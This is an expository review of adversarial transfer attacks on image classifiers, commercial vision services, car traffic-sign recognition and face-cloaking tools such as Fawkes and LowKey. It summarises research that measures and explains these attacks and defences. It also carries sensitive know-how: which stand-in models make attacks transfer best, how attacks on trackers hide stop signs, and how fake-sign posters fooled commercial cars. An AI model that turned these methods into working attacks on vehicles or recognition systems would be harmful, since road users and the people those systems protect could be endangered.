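If matching helps, an attacker should want to know whether the target is defended, and a company might prefer not to say. Fenaux and colleagues model this as a game in which the company chooses whether to defend its model and the attacker chooses a stand-in. For one of the attacks on ImageNet, these are the average error rates:

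| | Target undefended | Target defended |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended stand-in | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended stand-in | 34.84% | 36.41% |

A company that announces a defended model will face a defended stand-in and an error rate of 36.41%. Suppose instead that it says nothing and leaves the model undefended with probability q. The attacker then expects

undefended stand-in: 58.16q + 30.01(1 − q)

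defended stand-in: 34.84q + 36.41(1 − q)

The two are equal, at 36.07%, when q is about 0.215. Secrecy then helps the company by 0.34 points. Across all nine attacks, it helped in five cases on CIFAR-10, by an average of 0.46 points, and in six on ImageNet, by an average of 0.33. If the attacker can also choose the best attack for the situation, secrecy helps by 0.18 points on ImageNet and not at all on CIFAR-10.

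Fenaux and colleagues take this as evidence that transparency can reduce security. In their game it does, but only slightly, and the company avoids the loss only by actually leaving its model undefended about a fifth of the time. Without the announcement, an attacker does best in this example by using a defended stand-in 95% of the time, so the announcement adds little to what they would have assumed.

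The choice of stand-in matters far more than the secrecy. On CIFAR-10, the best attack built on an undefended stand-in raised the error rate of defended models by 4.6 percentage points, compared with 17.2 for the best attack built on a defended stand-in. Fenaux and colleagues therefore urge researchers to include defended stand-ins when they test new attacks or defences.

### Weaknesses that defences share

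If a defended stand-in helps even when its defence differs from the target's, the defences presumably share weaknesses. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simple attack that uses none of the usual tricks for improving transfer. The test used 500 pictures that every system compared had already labelled correctly, and the same limit of 4 out of 255.

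The paper's strongest evidence concerns purifiers, which are cleaning steps like the denoiser of 2018. It tests eight of them, each in front of the same undefended ResNet-50 classifier. Some blur or compress the picture, while others add noise and reconstruct it using a diffusion model, a type of image generator. Attacks built on the bare classifier fooled the eight purified systems 16.5% of the time on average. Attacks built on the classifier with a ninth purifier in front of it, a fast diffusion model, fooled them 79.5% of the time. (The paper's headline figure of 80.4% also counts the classifier with no purifier.) For DiffPure, a well-known diffusion purifier, the rate rose from 6.0% to 63.6%.

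All these systems used the same classifier, and the attacker had its weights. The experiment therefore shows that keeping the choice of purifier secret gives little protection. It does not show how well the attacks would work if the classifier were secret too.

The strength of the stand-in's defence mattered a great deal here, unlike in the comparison by Fenaux and colleagues. When Wang and colleagues built the attack through a simple averaging filter instead of the diffusion model, it fooled DiffPure only 7.4% of the time. Their explanation is that a weak purifier leaves many pixels open to useful changes, so the attack comes to depend on changes that a stronger purifier removes. Attacks built through the diffusion model, however, fooled the averaging filter 94.2% of the time.

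Attacks transferred much less often between adversarially trained classifiers than between purifiers. An attack built on one of these classifiers fooled another 5.8% of the time on average, compared with a white-box average of about 30%. The paper's subtitle, "One Breach Exposes the Family", therefore fits the purifiers better than these classifiers. Still, sharing a defence helped attacks transfer more than sharing an architecture did. Attacks built on an undefended ResNet-50 fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 0.4% of the time, while attacks built on three defended networks with other architectures fooled it about 7% of the time.

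In every comparison below, a defended stand-in gave a higher figure for a defended target than an undefended stand-in did.

| Test on a defended target | Undefended stand-in | Defended stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| Djilani and colleagues: one transfer attack on Swin-L, success rate | 0.53% | 8.16% |
| Fenaux and colleagues: 66 CIFAR-10 models, added errors | 2.5 points | 8.1 points |
| Fenaux and colleagues: 17 ImageNet models, added errors | 1.7 points | 4.0 points |
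| Wang and colleagues: adversarially trained ResNet-50, success rate | 0.4% | about 7% |
| Wang and colleagues: eight purifiers, success rate | 16.5% | 79.5% |

The results for undefended targets conflict. *RobustBlack* and the transparency study both found defended stand-ins much worse than undefended ones for building attacks on these targets. But when Wang and colleagues raised the limit on pixel changes to 16 out of 255, their simple attack fooled undefended classifiers 78.5% of the time when built on a defended Swin-B and 6.2% of the time when built on an undefended ResNet-50. The other two groups used a limit of 4 on ImageNet and mostly attacks designed to transfer between models, and either difference might explain the reversal.

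Wang and colleagues distrust the larger pixel limit of 16 because a change that big can damage a picture so much that many classifiers fail on it, whether or not they share a specific weakness. When they lowered the limit to 4, the average success rate of the best transfer attack from an undefended ResNet-50 fell from 71.9% to 14.3%. A published transfer rate therefore means very little without its pixel limit.

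### Four commercial services

All the targets so far were public research models. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) replayed attacks built on stand-ins against image-recognition services from Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu, whose models and training data were secret. They combined stand-ins with nine attack methods to make 180 settings, and applied each setting to 200 pictures per task. The two tasks were recognising objects and classifying faces by gender, though Google's service did not offer the second. The stand-ins varied in architecture, depth, training data and whether they started from a pretrained network. For the object task, the team trained them on only ten ImageNet classes with about 500 pictures each, to imitate an attacker with modest resources.

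Success was harder to define than in a laboratory. A research classifier assigns one label from a fixed list, while a commercial service returns several labels from a much larger, unknown list, each with a confidence score. For one baseball picture, Amazon's service returned "Sports" at 91.7%, "Sphere" at 86.7% and "Baseball" at 78.9%, all of them reasonable.

Mao and colleagues reviewed each service's labels for the original images and listed by hand those acceptable for each class. They ignored labels with confidence below 50% for Google and Amazon and below 10% for Alibaba and Baidu. An attack succeeded if no acceptable label remained. On the object task, average success rates across the settings with ResNet stand-ins ranged from about 6% to 23%, depending on the service. The team discourages ranking the companies by these figures, because the label lists and thresholds affect the results.

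Several laboratory findings did not hold on the commercial services. Earlier work had reported that attacks built on VGG networks, an older family of image models, transferred well to all kinds of targets, while attacks built on other families mostly did not. On the commercial services, none of the study's three architectures was consistently best. Because the study tested only three, this is stronger evidence against a general rule favouring VGG than it is evidence that architecture never matters.

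Earlier researchers had also favoured simpler stand-ins. Mao and colleagues found no steady trend with depth. Attacks built on a 16-layer VGG network had a success rate 7.8 points higher than those built on an 11-layer one, but the 13- and 19-layer versions did no better than the 11-layer one. Depth made no clear difference for ResNet stand-ins on the object task.

A stand-in can, it seems, be a better guide to one kind of failure and a worse guide to another. Starting from an already trained network made the stand-ins about 5% more accurate, and so perhaps more like an accurate commercial model. On the object task, attacks then removed the right label less often (by 1.8 points) but produced the same wrong label the stand-in had given more often (by 2.0 points). If similarity were a single scale, both rates would have moved in the same direction.

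Adversarially training the stand-in had no strong effect on attacks against the commercial services either. This is surprising given the large differences Fenaux and colleagues later measured. However, Mao and colleagues used only a basic form of adversarial training, and nobody outside the companies knew whether the targets were defended.

On the object task, FGSM, an attack that follows the gradient once, beat its repeated version, PGD, by about 7 points, confirming a counterintuitive laboratory result. When the attacker holds the model's weights, PGD should win, and Carlini and colleagues treat a win for FGSM in that setting as a sign of a mistake in the test. PGD probably fits the stand-in too closely. An evaluator who picks the attack that does best on the local model may therefore pick one that works poorly when replayed on another.

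On the object task, the target service and the attack method explained most of the variation in success rates. A statistical model using only the target service explained 64.5% of the variation. Adding the stand-in's training data and starting point raised this to 65.6%, and then adding the attack method raised it to 89.9%. Adding the stand-in's depth did not raise it further. These figures cover only ResNet stand-ins, so they don't measure any effect of architecture.

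Some of the attacks' success may have had little to do with the stand-ins. Mao and colleagues added random patterns, without using gradients, that moved every pixel value up or down by a tenth of the full range. They stopped when a pattern fooled the local model or after 1,000 attempts. These pictures fooled the four services between 16.5% and 39.1% of the time, more often than many of the proper attacks under the same limit. A tenth of the range is about 25 out of 255, six times the limit in the later ImageNet studies. So Wang and colleagues' warning about plain damage to the picture seems to apply here.

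### Between the image file and the model

A commercial service receives an image file, while a local test typically feeds numbers straight into the network. Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström (2025) argue in *Do Not Overestimate Black-box Attacks* that this difference has inflated published success rates. They studied attacks that query the target repeatedly and adjust the image based on its responses. In such a test, the local model stands in for the target itself, and the images are not replayed on another model.

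To send a photograph to a cloud model, the user's software normally encodes it as a JPEG file and uploads it. The service decodes the file, shrinks the picture to the size the network accepts and passes the resulting numbers to the network. Many researchers add the attack's changes after the shrinking, just before the numbers enter the network. An outside attacker has no access at that point, and adding the changes there helps the attack in three ways.

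The first is that the changes survive JPEG encoding. JPEG saves space by discarding detail, and some of the small pixel changes that make up an attack may be gone by the time the service decodes the file.

Resizing also makes the search harder. A network that takes pictures of 224 by 224 pixels receives 150,528 numbers, three colour values per pixel. A photograph of 1,024 by 768 pixels has about 2.36 million, so the attack has nearly 16 times as many to search over. Common shrinking methods also skip some of the original pixels. Changing a skipped pixel does not affect the answer, so an attack that estimates gradients from the effects of small changes gets no information from it. The secret sampling positions in the Gmail experiments obstructed attackers in much the same way.

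The last advantage is an error. An image file stores pixel values from 0 to 255, but the usual research software accepts any number, including negative ones. Suppose an attack may add up to 13 to each value and a pixel starts at 250. The local model will accept 263, but a real file stops at 255, so the change shrinks from 13 to 5. Wu and colleagues found that the code for one well-known method, the Bandits attack, did not keep values within the valid range, and so counted successes with images that could not be stored in a real file.

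Researchers ran three attacks on 1,000 pictures, one from each ImageNet class, with at most 1,000 queries per picture. They ran each attack once against local models and once through a cloud interface, where the attack had to alter the picture before it was encoded and resized. The Bandits attack did far worse through the cloud interface than against the local models. The Square attack, which changes square patches at random positions, also succeeded less often through the cloud interface and needed more queries. SimBA, the simplest of the three, had about the same low success rate in both settings, roughly 5% of the pictures.

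Wu and colleagues attribute most of the drop in the Square and Bandits attacks to resizing, but they did not test the three advantages separately. They also do not name the cloud service behind the results. They had built an open-source service, DeepAPI, which runs standard public models behind a realistic interface. If that was the target, the experiment isolates the effect of the steps before the model quite well, but provides no evidence about any company's own model.

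Researchers have practical reasons to test on a local model instead of a deployed service. Wu and colleagues put the price of a service such as Google's at about $1 per 1,000 requests, so testing 1,000 pictures with 1,000 queries each would cost about $1,000. At half a second to two seconds per answer, sending the queries one after another would take 6 to 23 days. A local model on a graphics card answers more than 100 queries a second.

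Leaving the preprocessing out of the stand-in makes the cloud service look easier to attack than it is, at least for attacks that don't account for encoding and resizing. In the denoiser test, the same omission had the opposite effect, making the defended system look safer than it was.

An attacker who accounts for preprocessing, such as encoding and resizing, can recover much of the lost effectiveness. Djilani and colleagues cite 2023 work by Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini, who found that preprocessing made attacks about seven times less effective when the attacker ignored it, but that attacks designed around it easily overcame it. Uesato and colleagues had seen the same with JPEG compression. Attacks built on the classifier alone reduced accuracy to 15% after the pictures were compressed, while an attack that queried the whole system, including compression, reduced it to zero. Correcting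 the pixel range in a local test removes successes that no attacker could have achieved. Adding encoding and resizing makes the test more realistic, but a low success rate afterwards means little unless the attack was also designed to withstand those steps.

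## Traffic sign recognition: a function that academic models lacked

A cloud image service alters a picture before its model receives it, and a local test can easily omit that step. In a car, the test can also omit important steps that come after the model. Many new cars have traffic sign recognition, which uses a camera and software to find road signs and show them on the dashboard. Academic researchers usually test an object detector in place of that software. An object detector is a neural network that finds and labels the objects in an image. It processes one video frame at a time, whereas the car has to use a stream of frames to make a single decision about whether to display a sign.

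*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) describes tests of four commercial car models against published attacks that were built on academic detectors. The researchers tested hiding attacks, which alter a real sign so that the system fails to report it. Faking attacks make the system report a sign where a person sees only a poster or graffiti.

### Three attacks and four cars

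The researchers chose the three published attacks they thought most likely to work on commercial cars. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues used the first attack, RP2, to make a detector miss a real stop sign by sticking two printed strips on it. *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018) describes the second attack, SIB, which also puts stickers on stop signs and works from up to 25 metres away. The third, FTE, comes from *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) and alters speed limit signs. Its designers had already tried it on one unnamed new car, which drove past an altered 40 km/h sign without displaying the limit.

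No code was available for the three attacks, so the researchers rebuilt them with advice from the original authors. They built each attack on two widely used detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, which stood in for the cars' unknown software.

The cars were from the 2023 and 2024 model years. Two recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, including one that did both, so there were five functions to attack. The researchers tested all 30 combinations of three attacks, two stand-ins and five functions, running each three times. They drove at 5 mph on a rooftop car park on sunny afternoons, starting about 50 metres from the sign. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, either before passing a stop sign or on passing a speed limit sign. With unaltered signs, all five functions worked in every run.

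### Checking the rebuilt attacks

A rebuilt attack may fail on a car because it was rebuilt poorly, which would widen the attack gap and make the car look more robust than it is. The researchers therefore had to show that their versions worked on academic models before they could attribute a failure on the road to the stand-ins.

| Attack | Success in original paper | Success when rebuilt | Original paper's success on other academic models | Combinations that worked on cars |
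|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 63.5% | 60.5% | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 60.5% | 84.5% | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 98.8% | 98.7% | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

Two of the rebuilt attacks came within three points of the original figures, and the third was 24 points stronger. The researchers attributed the differences to details such as attack settings and the real-world images used to tune the signs. Weak copies are therefore unlikely to explain the failures on cars, although the check does not show that the copies transfer to unfamiliar models as well as the originals did.

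A comparison of this kind can go wrong even with a faithful copy of the attack, if the copy of the model is different. In an earlier study by the same group, *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023), Wang, Luo and colleagues tested SIB with the actual signs its designers had shared. Faster R-CNN missed those signs only 5.2% of the time. Wang and colleagues suspect that their pretrained version of the detector differed from the one the designers had attacked.

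### What happened on the cars

The attack failed in all three runs for 28 of the 30 combinations and worked in all three for the other two. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' transfer tests on academic models.

The 51.6% average from the original papers is the share of video frames in which a detector missed the sign, while the 6.67% average from the car tests is the share of whole approaches to a sign in which the driver never got the information. Part of the drop could come from this change of measure, even if the cars' detectors were just as easy to fool as the academic ones.

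RP2 and SIB both succeeded against the stop sign function of the same car. RP2 worked every time, although its own paper had reported only 18.9% success for transfer. The difference is a little less surprising because Eykholt and colleagues had built their stickers on YOLO v2 and tested the transfer on Faster R-CNN, whereas the version that fooled the car was built on Faster R-CNN. The RP2 version built on YOLO v5 failed. SIB succeeded when built on YOLO v5 but failed when built on Faster R-CNN. An evaluator who used only one of these two models as a stand-in would have concluded that one of the attacks posed no threat to this car.

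Neither attack worked on the same car's speed limit function. The researchers suggest the manufacturer may tune accuracy separately for different signs. FTE had by far the highest published transfer rate but failed on every car, so the published rates did not help predict which attack would work.

### A car that remembers signs

While deciding how to score the tests, the researchers noticed that the cars did not display what their cameras were detecting at that moment. A speed limit appeared only when the car was about halfway past the sign, which makes sense because the new limit starts there. One car kept displaying a stop sign until it had passed the sign.

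To find out what the cars were storing, the researchers parked each one, showed it a sign for one to three seconds and then hid the sign for 20 to 60 seconds. They then drove past where the sign had been. Three of the four cars behaved in every run as if the sign were still there. The researchers call this *spatial memorisation*, meaning that the car remembers a detected sign until it has passed the sign's position, however long that takes. Ordinary object tracking, which links detections from one frame to the next, typically keeps a lost object for no more than three seconds.

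Spatial memorisation affects how the older results should be read. In 2018 Eykholt and colleagues expected that a real system would generally act on a majority of predictions. By that rule their stickers succeeded outdoors, because the detector missed the stop sign in 146 of 230 frames. But it found the sign in the other 84, and did so especially often as the stickers began to leave the camera's view. A car with spatial memorisation could store the sign from a short run of such frames, and the 146 misses would then make no difference.

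### Hiding every time and faking once

Suppose a car has n separate moments at which it could detect and store a sign, and an attack succeeds at each one with probability p. If the moments are independent, then

P(hiding succeeds) = p^n

P(faking succeeds) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

A hiding attack has to work at every moment, while a faking attack needs to work only once. If an attack has probability p = 0.9 of working at each of n = 10 moments, hiding succeeds with probability 0.9^10, or about 35%, and faking succeeds with probability 1 − 0.1^10, or 99.99999999%. A test that averages over frames would give 90% for both. With p = 0.2, faking would still succeed 89% of the time, but hiding would succeed only about once in ten million approaches.

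Independence is a simplification, because neighbouring frames look nearly the same and an attack that works in one will probably work in the next. In the extreme case, the attack works at all ten moments or at none, and both probabilities are 90%. The true probabilities for p = 0.9 probably lie between 90% and the figures above.

The formulas also assume that p stays the same all the way to the sign, which is rarely true. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* proposes replacing the usual average with system-level metrics, and shows why with an example in which the attack always fails in one stretch of the approach and always works in the other. The average success rate is 50%. But the system is certain to detect a real sign in the stretch where the attack fails, so the hiding rate is 0%, and it is certain to store a fake sign in the stretch where the attack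 works, so the faking rate is 100%.

The simple model gives the same answers if p is allowed to vary. Hiding succeeds with probability 0 × 1 = 0, and faking with probability 1 − (1 × 0) = 1. For a given average, uneven success makes hiding harder than p^n implies and makes faking easier. Similarity between neighbouring frames has the opposite effect, so neither p^n nor the average is a safe estimate on its own.

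### Faking signs on real cars

If this reasoning is right, tests on a detector alone should make faking attacks look weaker than they are on cars. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*. They used an image generator to design posters that a detector would classify as a traffic sign, though only 21% of the people they surveyed saw a real sign in them. In outdoor tests on academic detectors, the posters succeeded in 83.3% of frames. On two commercial cars, they succeeded in 97% of drives past the poster, with ten runs for each arrangement. The team moved each car away after every run to clear its memory.

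The rise from 83.3% to 97% overstates the effect, because the first figure includes fake stop signs, which did badly at night, while the cars were tested only in sunshine, with fake speed limit and "Children Crossing" signs. A fairer comparison is with the fake speed limit sign on Faster R-CNN, which the team had not used to design the sign. It succeeded in 84% of frames in sunshine, but in only 53% within five metres. That weakness at close range would probably ruin a hiding attack, but it hardly matters to a faking attack that has already succeeded from further away.

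Manufacturers seem to have added spatial memorisation so that the display shows the right sign at the right time. It can also defend against hiding attacks, but it helps faking attacks. A test of the detector alone misses both effects, so it can overstate a car's vulnerability to hiding attacks and understate its vulnerability to faking attacks.

### How much the memory explains

The 28 failures are weaker evidence for the spatial memorisation account than they first appear. One of the four cars had no spatial memorisation, yet its stop sign function resisted all six attacks. The only function that any attack fooled was in a car with memorisation. If memorisation were the whole explanation, the car without it should have been easier to fool. The researchers call memorisation only a possible major factor. The attacks may instead have transferred badly to unfamiliar detectors, as they often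 do between image classifiers. Nobody outside the manufacturers can switch off the memorisation and repeat the test.

Systems that researchers can inspect give clearer evidence that later processing matters. In *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019) studied object tracking with commonly recommended settings. At 30 frames a second, the tracker dropped an object only after 60 consecutive frames without a detection. They calculated that an ordinary hiding attack would need a success rate above 98% per frame to make the tracker drop an object. If frames were independent, an attack with a 98% success rate would hide the object for 60 frames in a row only about 30% of the time.

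Tracking compensates for a detector's occasional mistakes, and here it also blocked attacks, though it wasn't designed to. This protection depended on attackers ignoring the tracker. Jia and colleagues then attacked the tracker itself by slightly shifting the reported position of an object, so that the tracker follows it in the wrong direction and loses it. With three frames attacked, this worked nearly 100% of the time, compared with at most 25% for attacks aimed only at detection.

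In 2023, Wang and colleagues used a simulation to test whether altered stop signs would make a car fail to stop. They filmed the signs outdoors, measured how often four detectors missed them at each distance, and fed those rates into a simulated car with tracking, planning and control. The most effective attack had a 71.2% success rate against the detector, but none of the attacks made the simulated car run a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph, because the tracker always picked up the sign before the car had to brake.

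Even in the 71.2% figure, the stickers account for only about five percentage points. That figure is the average miss rate over nine distance bands from 4 to 45 metres, and the detector, YOLO v2, also failed to detect an unaltered stop sign beyond 20 metres. Its miss rate without any attack, averaged in the same way, is 66.4%.

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks around the car's braking distance and the apparent size of the sign as the car approaches, which raised the rate of stop sign violations by around 70 percentage points. Much of the safety in the first simulation therefore came from weaknesses in the attacks. The same may be true of the commercial cars, since nobody designed the three attacks tested on them to defeat spatial memorisation.

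### Limits of the road tests

Four cars and two types of sign are a small sample. The researchers agreed with the manufacturers to partly hide the brands, so readers know only that the four cars came from a list of five models by Tesla, Toyota, Nissan, Mazda and Hyundai. Readers cannot tell which car had the vulnerable stop sign function or check whether an update has fixed it. The researchers estimate that their results cover at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate seems generous because it counts the sales of all five brands and assumes that one model represents everything a brand sells.

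Three runs also provide little evidence about any single combination. An attack that works half the time would still fail all three runs in one case out of eight. The low overall success rate is much more reliable because it is based on 90 runs, 84 of which failed.

The low driving speed may have made the hiding attacks less effective. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph, but less than four at 30 mph. If it needs one second to store a sign, it has about 22 chances at the lower speed and three or four at the higher. If the probability of hiding the sign at each moment is p = 0.9, and the moments are independent, hiding would succeed about 10% of the time over 22 chances and 66% over four. Hiding attacks could therefore work better at normal road speeds than they did in the car park, though speed also changes the camera's images.

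An older road test had a much higher success rate, but it measured something different. Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, altered speed limit signs so that the system would read a different limit, and drove one unnamed car past them at 30 to 70 km/h. About 40% of the signs fooled it. But the team had generated about 1,500 candidates, shown them to a second stand-in on a television screen, and printed only a selection of those that did best. They also counted an attack as failed when the car did not react to the sign at all, which is the result a hiding attack aims for.

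## Face-protection tools tuned on public recognition models

Makers of photo-cloaking tools have the same problem as the researchers who altered traffic signs, because they tune their changes on public models and cannot inspect the system they need to fool. That system belongs to a *tracker*, meaning anyone who collects photos posted online in order to recognise the same people in new, ordinary photos.

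### How Fawkes alters a photo

Most face recognition systems contain a *feature extractor*, a network that turns a photo of a face into a list of numbers called features. Two photos of the same person should give similar lists, so the system uses the distance between two lists to measure how similar the faces are.

Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, described a tool that gives one person's photos the features of another. To protect Alice, Fawkes picks someone from a public dataset whose features are very unlike hers. For each of her photos x, it then looks for the small change δ that minimises

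distance(Φ(x + δ), Φ(y)), with visible change no greater than ρ

where Φ is the feature extractor, y is a photo of the other person and ρ is a limit on how much the picture may visibly change. A tracker who trains on the altered photos learns the wrong features for Alice. When a street camera then photographs her real face, the system should match it to somebody else. This works only if somebody else in the system looks more like the real Alice than her altered photos do. In one test, Fawkes protected the user 68% of the time when the tracker's model covered two people, and more than 99% of the time when it covered more than six.

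Photo changes tuned on one feature extractor shifted a user's features much less on another. Shan and colleagues therefore adversarially trained their tool's extractor, which raised protection to at least 95% for every combination of extractors they tried.

They also tested three commercial services with 82 photos of one co-author. They uploaded altered versions of 50 photos, then asked each service to identify the person in the other 32, which were unaltered. The *protection rate* is the share of those 32 photos that a service failed to match to the right person. With an ordinary extractor as the stand-in, Fawkes achieved a protection rate of 100% on Microsoft Azure, 34% on Amazon Rekognition and 0% on the Chinese service Face++. With the adversarially trained extractor, it achieved 100% on all three.

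### LowKey and a larger test

Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021), in *LowKey*, objected that this test was very small and that large recognition systems do not usually train on each individual. Such systems compare a new photo with a gallery of labelled ones and return the closest matches. Their tool, LowKey, alters each gallery photo to move its features as far as possible from the original's on four feature extractors at once, with a penalty for visible change. The search also includes face detection, alignment and resizing, and uses each altered photo both with and without blur, to help the changes survive a commercial system's unknown processing.

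Cherepanova and colleagues tested both tools on FaceScrub, a public collection of celebrity photos. They altered the gallery photos of 100 people and asked Amazon's and Microsoft's services to identify those people in new photos. These are the percentages that the services recognised:

| Gallery photos | Amazon, closest match | Amazon, 50 closest | Microsoft, closest match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 93.7% | 95.4% | 90.5% |
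| Altered by Fawkes | 77.5% | 94.9% | 74.2% |
| Altered by LowKey | 0.6% | 2.4% | 0.1% |

Fawkes had a protection rate of 100% on Amazon in its makers' test but only 22.5% in this one, and Amazon would have missed 6.3% of the photos without protection. The new test included many strangers' faces, which should, if anything, have made it easier to hide. Differences in how the tests counted success may explain part of the drop. Shan and colleagues describe Amazon's service as reporting a match only above a similarity threshold, so weakening the match could be enough to protect a photo there. In a ranking, a weak match still identifies Alice if nobody else is closer. The companies may also have changed their services between the two tests.

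LowKey did much worse on full-size photos. In a test with ten people, Amazon's 50 closest matches included the right person 32.5% of the time at LowKey's strongest setting and 94.5% at its weakest. Cherepanova and colleagues attribute the weaker results on full-size photos to the services' hidden detection, alignment and resizing steps, which affect large pictures more. They also warn that systems built to be robust might defeat LowKey.

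### When the recogniser changes

In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021), Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues tested what happens when a tracker switches to a different recogniser. They used more than 50,000 FaceScrub photos of 530 celebrities, treating 70% of each person's photos as already posted online and keeping the rest for testing. In each run, one celebrity played the protected user, and the tool altered all their posted photos at its strongest setting. The recogniser then matched each test photo to the posted photo with the closest features. The researchers did this for 20 users and averaged the protection rates.

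The researchers compared seven feature extractors: five established face models, the newer MagFace, and a version of CLIP, OpenAI's general-purpose image model, that they had fine-tuned on faces.

| Recogniser | Original Fawkes (July 2020) | Fawkes 1.0 (April 2021) | LowKey (January 2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebFace | Protected; Fawkes was tuned on this model | Protected | Protected |
| FaceNet, VGG-Face, ArcFace | Little effect | Protected | Protected |
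| Celeb1M | Little effect | 100% protected; Fawkes 1.0 was tuned on this model | Protected |
| MagFace (March 2021) | Little effect | Failed | Protected |
| Fine-tuned CLIP (original CLIP: January 2021) | Little effect | Failed | 16% protected |

On WebFace, the three tools had protection rates of 55% to 77%, compared with an 8% error rate for users who had not altered their photos. LowKey's 16% protection rate on the fine-tuned CLIP model is less than it seems, because that model misidentified about 8% of faces anyway. The researchers found the same pattern on a second collection with 150 celebrities.

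The face experiments show that changing the recogniser can remove the protection, but they are weaker evidence on whether protection that works on today's recognisers fades with time. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues attribute these failures to progress in face recognition, noting that Fawkes appeared in July 2020 and failed against MagFace, released in March 2021. But the original Fawkes also failed against FaceNet, VGG-Face and ArcFace, all older than the tool. Fawkes 1.0 came out a month after MagFace, and LowKey appeared in the same month as CLIP.

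A separate experiment on ordinary image classification tested the effect of time more directly. The researchers built attacks on four classifiers available in 2015, then tried the altered pictures on later ones. A network from December 2015 labelled only 8% of the altered pictures correctly, compared with 76% of the originals. One from October 2020 still labelled 57% correctly, compared with 83% of the originals. But accuracy on the altered pictures did not rise steadily between those dates. One 2018 network reached 49% and one from 2019 only 26%, so a model's training data and design probably matter as well as its date.

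All seven recognisers were themselves stand-ins for whatever a real tracker uses, and the researchers did not test a commercial service. This matters more when a tool succeeds than when it fails. If a recogniser that anyone can download or build identifies people despite Fawkes, a tracker can adopt that recogniser. But if a tool defeats that recogniser, its user still knows little about whether it would defeat the tracker's own system.

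### Training on the tools' own output

Because the tools are public, a tracker can train a recogniser to defeat them instead of waiting for a better one. In another experiment, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues ran photos of 265 FaceScrub celebrities through the tools, then fine-tuned the WebFace extractor to recognise each person in both the original and the altered photos. They needed only the tools' outputs and didn't have to know how the tools worked.

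The fine-tuned extractor defeated all three tools, even for people whose photos it had not seen in training. ICLR Blogposts' *Data Poisoning is Hitting a Wall*, a review of the work, reports that the extractor's error rate was then 5–8% for both protected and unprotected users. Before this training, protection on WebFace had been at least 55%, so the attack gap for a test against the standard extractor was at least 47 percentage points.

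This training is easier than ordinary adversarial training because the altered photos are fixed, so the attacker can't respond to each improvement in the model. The researchers also trained a detector on photos of 25 people, and it identified altered photos of 20 others with 99.8% accuracy for both LowKey and Fawkes 1.0 at its strongest setting. A tracker could use such a detector to discard altered photos and keep any unaltered ones.

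A tool could make this harder by giving each user a secret source of randomness, so that a recogniser trained on one user's altered photos would not learn to handle another's. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues call designing such a tool an open problem. Fawkes 1.0 added some randomness to its choice of models, according to Softpedia's *What's new in Fawkes 1.0* (2023), but the fine-tuned extractor defeated that version too.

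### The argument about time

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues go further and argue that no tool of this kind can protect people in the long run. Their argument has five premises:

1. The user alters a photo once, before posting it.
2. A tracker who has copied the photo keeps that version.
3. The tracker can run a new recogniser on old photos.
4. Some future recogniser will resist the alteration.
5. The user's face changes slowly enough for old photos to remain useful.

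Let F(t) be the set of recognisers available by time t, and let e(f) be the protection rate of a given set of posted photos against recogniser f. A tracker who can choose the best recogniser leaves the user with

protection at time t = min of e(f) over all f in F(t)

Old recognisers remain available as new ones are added, so this minimum can fall but never rise. Posting new photos protected by a better tool does not change e(f) for the old photos, and the tracker can ignore the new ones.

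Users almost certainly alter a photo only once. They can replace it on their own page, but that helps only if no tracker has copied it yet. Trackers may not keep every copy, and a law could require them to delete the copies they have, but users cannot count on either. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that people need legislation restricting face recognition.

Rerunning recognition on old photos takes computing time, and a tracker might hesitate to use a more robust recogniser if it were less accurate. The researchers avoided this loss of accuracy by using MagFace first and a robust model only when MagFace's confidence was low. The combination was at least as accurate as MagFace alone on unaltered photos and also resisted the tools. On ageing, they cite earlier work in which a model trained on photos of people at 20 could reliably recognise them at 30.

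The premise about future recognisers is the least certain, since nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* argues that ten years of changes in model design have not removed the basic weakness these tools exploit. Even if that is true, a new recogniser can remain vulnerable to new attacks and still resist the particular changes in Alice's old photos, as CLIP did with LowKey. To stay protected, she needs those changes to work on every later recogniser a tracker might use.

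Even if all five premises hold, they do not establish how soon the protection will fail. Someone hiding from a stalker this year may benefit from a tool that stops working in three years, provided they know it is temporary. As Radiya-Dixit and colleagues point out, the danger is that people will post photos they would otherwise have kept private.

A more immediate problem for many users is that they already have unaltered photos online. With closest-match recognition, one such photo may be enough to identify Alice, because a new picture of her will probably match it better than any altered one. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found that a single unaltered photo could greatly reduce protection. In the Fawkes team's tests, where the tracker trained a classifier instead, protection fell below 39% once more than 15% of the user's photos were unaltered.

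### Replies and updates

The objection about future models dates back to the release of Fawkes. On 22 July 2020, FLHerne (2020), a reader of the technology site LWN, wrote in *Image "Cloaking" for Personal Privacy* that the altered photos would stay online indefinitely while recognition systems improved. Shan and colleagues had already conceded in their paper that Fawkes was not future-proof. When they tested it against a recogniser with much stronger adversarial training than their own extractor, protection fell to 64%, although a more visible alteration restored it to 100%. Ben Zhao, a member of the team, told UChicago CS that he expected countermeasures in the short term but a lasting role for such tools.

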